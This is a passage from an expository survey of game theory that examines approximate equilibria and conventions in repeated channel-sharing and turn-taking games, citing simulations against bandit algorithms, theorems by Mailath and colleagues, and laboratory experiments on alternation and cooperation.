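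With the indifference period, courtesy earns 99% of an equal share in the largest system, where it previously made a loss. Danassis and Faltings conclude that the period satisfies their rationality requirement. The period removes the penalty for delay, but collisions reduce payoffs as much as before, and an agent can still avoid most of them by insisting on one slot. In the largest system, insisting would gain the agent about 37 transmissions, more than the 23 it gains at δ = 0.99 without the period, although 37 is now under 1% of its payoff. With 16 agents, the gain is about 5.5 transmissions, or 6.5%.

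### Against bandit algorithms

The 2019 simulations mainly compared courtesy with bandit algorithms, which learn the option with the highest payoff by trying the options and recording the results. Danassis and Faltings used EXP3, EXP4 and EXP4.P, which do not assume that payoffs follow a fixed distribution, and CEXP3, a variant of EXP3 that learns separately for each signal value. They helped the bandits by restricting EXP4 and EXP4.P to the fair allocations that courtesy can reach and by letting all the bandits use the same monitoring authorities.

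In systems of up to 256 agents, courtesy was more than a hundred times faster than the bandits, and it reached full use of the channels, which the bandits never quite did. In larger systems, with up to 16,384 agents, it was between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster than EXP3. In several of these larger runs, EXP3 did not reach even 90% use within 150 million rounds.

The bandits' payoffs at δ = 0.99 ranged from −59 to −100. An agent that collides in every round gets −100, so the bandits in the largest system collided in almost every round that carried significant weight under discounting. Bandits keep trying every option now and then, and with hundreds of agents doing so at once, collisions never stop. Courteous agents, by contrast, never access a resource they know is taken.

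The courtesy convention had a Jain fairness index of 1 in every system, as its quota guarantees. EXP3's index was 1/K, the same as if a fixed group of R agents kept all the resources. EXP4 stayed above 0.9, while EXP4.P fell to 0.75 with 256 agents.

These results are good evidence that a built-in convention settles much faster than general-purpose learning. They are not evidence about the tolerance, because all the agents in a run followed the same algorithm and none tried to exploit the others. At δ = 0.99 the bandits are also a weak baseline, because staying off beats all of them.

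### Later work on similar games

*Scalable Multi-agent Coordination and Resource Sharing* (Danassis, 2022) extends the back-off idea to agents that prefer some resources to others. An agent is more likely to give way if it has good alternatives, and the method handles up to a million agents.

Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, study selfish players who share channels of different and unknown quality. There are at least as many channels as players, so the conflict is over the good ones. The paper uses an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε is an additive bound on the total undiscounted reward a player can gain by deviating over T rounds. Rules that let the first player to find a good channel keep it do badly by this measure, because a selfish player can cut its search short and claim the best channel early. Boursier and Perchet's own rule first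 ranks the players by a random contest much like the one in the courtesy convention, then has them rotate through the best channels.

The tolerance of that rule grows like log T, so the total gain from deviating grows slowly while the average gain per round vanishes. Boursier and Perchet prove that no rule can be both efficient and robust if each player sees only its own reward, because the others cannot tell a channel occupied by a selfish player from a dead one. When players observe collisions, they can use them to communicate and to trigger permanent punishment. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) also describes a later algorithm that is robust to selfish players when a collision still yields some reward.

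*Repeated Games, Optimal Channel Capture, and Open Problems for Slotted Multiple Access* (Neely, 2021) returns to two agents, one channel and no collision cost. Over seven semesters, students in a course at the University of Southern California entered programs in a tournament of 100-round games. The instructor's entry, 4-State, won every time. It transmits at random until one player gets through, then takes turns. On its own turn it keeps transmitting until it succeeds, so an opponent that refuses to yield gets nothing more. If the opponent leaves its turn unused, 4-State takes the free rounds until there is a collision.

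Neely proves that no program scores better against a copy of itself than 4-State does, and notes that 4-State never loses a game by more than one point. At most 100 transmissions can succeed, so with that margin an opponent can score no more than 50. Two copies of 4-State waste about one round on average before the first success and score about 49.5 each. Judged from the start of the game, a deviator therefore gains at most about half a transmission, which limits the tolerance without any quota or authority. The program achieves this by never giving way on its own turn, where a courteous agent would sometimes back off. It also relies on each player working out from the channel what the other did, which is easy with two players and much harder with sixteen.

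## Whether agents will forgo a small gain

The definition of an approximate equilibrium limits how much an agent could gain by breaking a convention, but it doesn't explain why the agent would forgo that gain. Predicting compliance therefore requires a further premise. It could be that the better strategy takes more effort than the gain justifies, or that the model's payoffs are only roughly right, so a gain that small may not exist.

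### The cost of finding something better

The cartel firms in Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* are satisfied to get close to their best responses. Radner's later essay *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* (1996) doesn't discuss approximate equilibria, but it gives a possible reason. Decisions use up resources, because people have to observe, remember, compute and communicate. On this reading, ε stands for the resources needed to find and carry out the best response, and an agent that passes up a gain smaller than ε is behaving sensibly.

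Radner distinguishes such costs from what he calls truly bounded rationality, in which people don't know the logical consequences of what they know. Leonard Savage, who set out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, admitted that nobody could plan even a picnic by working through every contingency. An agent could likewise know the coin-then-alternate rule, the discount factor and the collision cost without knowing that it would do better to stay off the channel.

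Treating ε as the effort of finding a better strategy raises a difficulty. To know that the gain is below ε, an agent must know roughly what its best response is worth, and by then it has done most of the search. A published bound avoids this problem. If a designer proves that breaking the coin-then-alternate rule never gains an agent more than a quarter of a transmission, the agents can skip the search.

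A gain of a quarter of a transmission wouldn't justify much thought, but under the courtesy convention a relative tolerance of 10% can allow a gain of more than 100 transmissions. A manufacturer could also calculate the better strategy once and install it in a million sensors.

Effort also poorly explains why agents would follow the coin-then-alternate rule. With c = 1, the better strategy is to stay off until the other agent gets through. This is easier than flipping coins, so an agent that avoids effort would do it even without looking for a gain. Effort better explains why agents would use a fair coin instead of calculating the exact equilibrium probability, which would gain each agent only 0.10 at δ = 0.9.

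An agent that doesn't care about a loss of 0.215 has no particular reason to follow the convention. Against a partner that flips a fair coin, it could access the channel with any probability from 0 to 1/2. A cost of changing strategy is a better reason to expect compliance. If the sensors ship with the rule installed and reprogramming one costs more than 0.215, its owner will keep the rule.

### Payoffs that are only roughly right

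Nobody knows exactly how much payoff a sensor loses in a collision. Mailath and colleagues consider an analyst who knows the payoffs approximately and doesn't want to overlook any equilibrium of the real game. Suppose a player gets 0 from L and ε/2 from R in the model, but ε/2 from L and 0 from R in the real game. The real game's only equilibrium is L, but the model's only exact equilibrium is R. An analyst who allows a tolerance of ε in the model will still include L among the possible equilibria.

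Their theorem applies to two games in which each player's payoffs differ by less than ε/2 in every round, after every history. Every exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of one game is a contemporaneous approximate equilibrium of the other, with tolerance εD. The factor D is the sum of the discount weights, 1/(1 − δ), and it appears because small errors in each round add up. If δ = 0.9 and the model's payoffs are wrong by less than 0.01 per round, an exact equilibrium of the real game can have a tolerance of up to 0.2 in the model.

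Conversely, if a convention without randomisation is a contemporaneous ε-equilibrium, it is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs in each round differ from the original ones by less than ε/2.

The proof builds that game by adding a bonus to the payoff of the prescribed action at each history, equal to the most an agent could gain by departing once from the convention. A bonus in one round changes what earlier rounds are worth, so the construction starts at a distant round T, works back to the beginning, and then lets T grow without limit. With the bonuses, following the convention is never worth more than the best response was worth in the original game. Without them, it was worth less than ε below that best response, so every bonus is less than ε. No single departure is now profitable, so the convention is an exact equilibrium. Subtracting ε/2 from every payoff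 doesn't change incentives, and it leaves each payoff within ε/2 of its original value.

If an analyst ignores battery use, the convention in which the two agents leave the small spare slot beside their channel idle has a tolerance of 1 at δ = 0.99. But if sending a message in that slot uses battery charge worth as much as the message, leaving the slot idle is a best response, and the convention is an exact equilibrium.

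There is no such theorem for the ex ante test. In the prisoner's dilemma with 201 rounds, trigger strategies have an ex ante tolerance of only 0.000035, but they become an exact equilibrium only if the payoff from cooperating in the last round rises by a full point relative to defecting.

The theorem shows that the convention is an exact equilibrium of some nearby game, but the bonuses in that game reward whatever the convention prescribes. Ordinary errors in measuring payoffs have no reason to follow this pattern, and are as likely to increase a temptation to deviate as to remove it. At δ = 0.9, the coin-then-alternate rule has a tolerance of 0 if the true loss from a collision is 0.526, and 0.670 if the loss is 2. The theorem therefore shows that an analyst can't rule the convention out, but gives no reason to expect it. A small preference for following rules would produce the right kind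 of bonuses, and whether people have one is an empirical question.

### Why the theorem fails for randomised rules

The second part of the theorem doesn't hold for strategies that randomise. Mailath and colleagues show this with a two-by-two game, and the same thing happens in one round on the channel. Suppose that agent 2 stays off and agent 1 accesses the channel with probability 0.99. Staying off is much worse for agent 1 than accessing, but its probability is so small that this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. In any game with payoffs within 0.005 of these, accessing is still much better for agent 1, so it accesses for certain in every exact equilibrium where agent 2 stays off.

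A footnote credits a referee with a possible repair, which is to let the agent see a random draw before it acts and to test its choice after each result. This has the same effect as the stricter definition that tests every action a rule may prescribe, so agent 1's strategy fails.

A particular randomised rule can still be an exact equilibrium of a nearby game, even though the theorem fails for randomised rules in general. At δ = 0.9, the coin-then-alternate rule becomes an exact equilibrium if the agent that first gets through earns 0.024 more per round from then on, and the other earns 0.024 less. This works because the fair coin is optimal when going first is worth exactly one transmission more than going second, and the change in payoffs produces that difference. A designer of a randomised rule has to look for such a game case by case.

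### Do people settle on conventions?

Kuzmics and colleagues ran 13 laboratory sessions at the California Institute of Technology in 2010, with undergraduates filling 179 places. In each of a session's ten matches, the computer put the subjects into new groups of two or three to play a repeated allocation game. The roles were worth, for example, 30 and 10 points in pairs, or 30, 20 and 10 in groups of three, and any clash left the whole group with nothing.

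Some matches lasted 20 rounds. In others, the experimenters rolled two dice after every round and ended the match if the total was three or less, which gives an effective discount factor of 11/12. Subjects saw only their own payoffs in three of the three-player sessions, while in the other five they also saw the others' actions once the group had broken symmetry.

| | Two players | Three players, own payoff only | Three players, actions shown |
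|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds coordinated after symmetry broke | 93% | 34% | 68% |
| Groups that took turns perfectly from then on | 81% | 3% | 30% |
| Groups taking turns at the end of the match | 89% | 5% | 52% |

In the three-player rows, taking turns includes what Kuzmics and colleagues call flipping, in which two players swap the best and worst roles and the third keeps the middle one. Three players who choose roles at random coordinate 22% of the time, so 34% is only modestly better than chance. When a group failed to coordinate, a player who saw only a payoff of zero couldn't tell who had clashed with whom. Showing the actions doubled the coordination rate.

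In one two-player session, the screen showed the difference between the players' total payoffs, to encourage them to give the better role to whoever was behind. Still, 74% of pairs alternated roles from the first success to the end, although rotation gives a pair up to 1% less expected payoff than an exactly equal split.

The 1% is a joint loss that neither player could recover alone. Once a pair is alternating, each player does best by continuing, so neither is forgoing an individual gain. The sessions show that people settle for a simple convention when a slightly better but much more complicated one exists.

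The temptation comes earlier, while the players are still choosing at random. Suppose the roles are worth 30 and 1, the chance of another round is 11/12, and a partner asks for each role half the time. A player who always asks for the better role then expects about 179 points in total, about 4% more than the 172 expected by a player who also mixes evenly. In equilibrium, both players ask for the better role 62.5% of the time, which removes this gain.

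People often alternate in other experiments too, but some choose an equal split that pays less. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), pairs played together for 20 rounds at a time, with two unequal outcomes, each worth 300 in total, and a third that paid each player 100. Alternation was the most common strategy whether the unequal outcomes paid 180 and 120, 220 and 80, or 250 and 50, but more pairs settled on the equal option as the gap widened. Alternating would have earned each player an average of 150 per round, so these pairs gave up a third of what they could have earned. Choosing the equal option is a best response to a partner who does the same, so it would also pass a test for approximate equilibrium.

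In repeated games where the players disagree about which outcome is better, *Learning to alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2025) reports that pairs commonly either settle quickly on one unequal equilibrium, without sharing, or learn to alternate. Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, found that a signal with no effect on payoffs greatly helped pairs to coordinate and alternate when they could change their actions at any moment. People coordinate much less well without repetition, and *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites miscoordination rates of up to 60% in one-shot games of this kind.

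### Do people resist a temptation?

A better test needs a game in which taking turns is efficient but the player giving way would rather not. *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* (Sibly, Tisdell and Evans, 2015) reports an experiment with such a game, alongside an ordinary allocation game. For illustration, suppose two players get 4 each if both act tough, but if only one does, that player gets 7 and the other gets 3. Acting tough always earns more in a single round, and over a known number of rounds the only equilibrium is for both to act tough throughout. Taking turns would give each player an average of 5 per round.

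Subjects took turns about equally often in both kinds of game. Sibly and colleagues explain this with three types of players. Cooperative players get extra satisfaction, B, from doing their part when they expect the other player to do the same. Self-seeking players care only about money, and competitive players hate to fall behind. In the example, a cooperative player gives way if B exceeds 1, the difference between 4 and 3. B works exactly like the bonus in the proof by Mailath and colleagues.

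A self-seeking player may also take turns to keep a partner cooperating, but will stop in the last round, so behavior in that round separates the types. In a version where subjects met several partners in succession, the three types accounted for a large majority of subjects. Because only some people will forgo a gain to maintain a convention, a designer can't assume the same tolerance for everybody.

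The evidence that the size of the gain matters comes from *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners, more than 30 times per session. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points and mutual defection paid 4 or 8. If only one player defected, the defector got 14 or 18 and the cooperator got 0. In most versions, when players could switch at any moment, the median pair cooperated about 90% of the time. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, cooperation was less than half as common, and with a single choice it almost disappeared. In further sessions with between 2 and 60 rounds per minute, cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter.

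Exact equilibrium predicts constant defection for any finite number of rounds. A result of Radner's from 1986 explains the pattern better. Write x for the lone defector's payoff, y for the payoff from mutual defection and T for the number of rounds. Suppose a player cooperates until the other defects, and in any case defects in the last round. If the other player follows the same plan but stops cooperating at some earlier time, the first player's average payoff falls short of the best response by at most

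(x + y − 10)/T.

With the mildest payoffs, 14 and 4, the shortfall is 1 point in a game of eight rounds and 0.13 points in a game of 60. Subjects earned 5 cents per point, so the shortfall is worth five cents in the shorter game and less than one cent in the longer. With payoffs of 18 and 8, the amounts are twice as large. A player who defects much too early can lose far more. The experiment varied how quickly players could respond, which changes both the gain from defecting and the loss when the other player defects first, so it doesn't isolate a willingness to forgo small gains. But the results are what one would expect if people ignored about a cent and responded to ten cents.

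### Too many approximate equilibria

A tolerance that admits a good convention also admits many others. In the coin-then-alternate example at δ = 0.9, only one access probability, 0.432, gives an exact equilibrium, but a tolerance of 0.215 admits every probability from about 0.37 to 0.5. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon 1996) showed that in finitely repeated games with smooth payoffs, a very small ε can support full cooperation until just before the end, while the exact equilibrium may have none. In a continuous-time prisoner's dilemma, a 1993 result by James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod, which Friedman and Oprea review, allows almost any pattern of play that gives each player at least the mutual-defection payoff.

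We can't use an ε-equilibrium to predict what agents will do without some account of how they select it. This is a serious objection, but it also applies to exact equilibria of repeated games. In Radner's bargaining example, a buyer and a seller submit sealed bids and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. This game has infinitely many exact equilibria, ranging from efficient to worthless. In experiments, subjects rarely used equilibrium strategies, but on average they earned about as much as they would have in the efficient equilibrium.

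A convention designer has an easier task than a forecaster because the designer names one rule, and the tolerance then measures how much any agent could gain by ignoring it. Agents unsure which rule their partner follows can also look for a strategy that does fairly well against all the likely ones, as late defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. A fair coin does this to some extent, since it falls short of the best response by at most 0.215 against a partner using any probability between 0.37 and 0.5.

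### Preferring to conform

David Lewis required the parties to a convention to prefer conforming when the others do. Under the coin-then-alternate rule, an agent that sees heads would rather not transmit, so the coin-flipping stage fails his test even if everyone follows it. The alternating stage passes this part of the test because an agent that departs from it loses a transmission or suffers a collision.

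An agent could prefer to obey the coin for reasons outside the model's payoffs. If it values obeying at 0.24 of a transmission per flip, obeying becomes a best response. That would be a fairly strong preference for following a coin. Experiments by Sibly and colleagues suggest that some people have a similar preference for taking turns with a partner, which is a more natural thing to care about.

The other reply is to stop calling these rules conventions. Designers of rules for sensors don't need them to be conventions in Lewis's sense, and "a rule that nobody can gain much by breaking" describes what the tolerance establishes. This seems the better reply, because adding a small taste for conformity whenever an agent lacks a reason to conform makes every approximate equilibrium exact by assumption.

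### Small private gains and large joint losses

The tolerance measures what one agent gains by deviating when all the others comply. It does not measure the effect of several agents deviating together. In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that the individual and joint effects can be very different in size. A firm that is already charging its best price loses very little by leaving that price unchanged after a small shock, because its profit curve is nearly flat there. The loss is proportional to the square of the change in the best price. But if many firms leave their prices unchanged, total output can shift by an amount proportional to the shock itself.

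In their case the harm comes from agents that ignore a small gain, whereas under the coin-then-alternate rule it comes from agents that take one. At δ = 0.9 and c = 1, an agent that stays off the channel until the other gets through gains 0.215, and the other's expected payoff rises by even more, from 4.091 to 4.785. If both do it, nobody ever uses the channel and each gets 0. Less extreme versions of this deviation have the same problem.

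| How long an agent stays off before it starts flipping | Its gain if only it does this | Each agent's loss if both do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.118 | 0.41 |
| 5 rounds | 0.211 | 1.68 |
| Until the other gets through | 0.215 | 4.09 |

The same thing happens under the courtesy convention. With 16 agents, 4 channels and δ = 0.99, an agent that insists on one slot gets about 20.7, while courteous agents average 15.7. If all 16 insisted on a randomly chosen channel at the first signal value, an agent would have its channel to itself only 1.3% of the time, and the average payoff would be about −25.

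People do sometimes get stuck waiting for each other. Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Courtesy Game*, model two cars meeting at a narrow stretch of road. If one driver waits, the driver who goes first gets 20 points and the one who waits gets 10. If both go, they have to slow down and get 10 each, and if both wait, they get nothing. Some subjects played ten rounds with the same partner, and a few of these pairs learned to take turns, usually because one player took the lead. But fixed pairs also both waited more often than pairs that changed every round, so keeping the same partner did not significantly improve efficiency. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that courtesy needs explicit rules about who goes first.

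In the channel game, staying off gives a higher payoff than following the rule only while it is rare. Suppose an agent meets a random partner, and some partners stay off until the other agent gets through. If more than about 4.3% of partners do this, the agent does better by following the rule. Agents that adjust to one another would therefore stop switching to staying off long before most of them had done so. When the two strategies do equally well, each agent's expected payoff is 4.12, slightly more than if everyone followed the rule.

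An agent can also learn from a long silence. If its partner is flipping a fair coin each round, an agent that stays off will see ten silent rounds in a row only about once in a thousand tries. After that many, it should conclude that the partner is waiting too, and access the channel. If both agents do this in the same round, they will collide, and they will already have lost about two-thirds of the game's value to the delay, but they won't stay silent forever.

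An exact equilibrium, with a tolerance of zero, would not avoid the problem either. If both agents access with probability 0.432, each is indifferent between accessing and staying off. Either could therefore stay off until the other got through without lowering its own expected payoff. If both did this, neither would ever access, and each would lose its entire expected payoff of 4.19.
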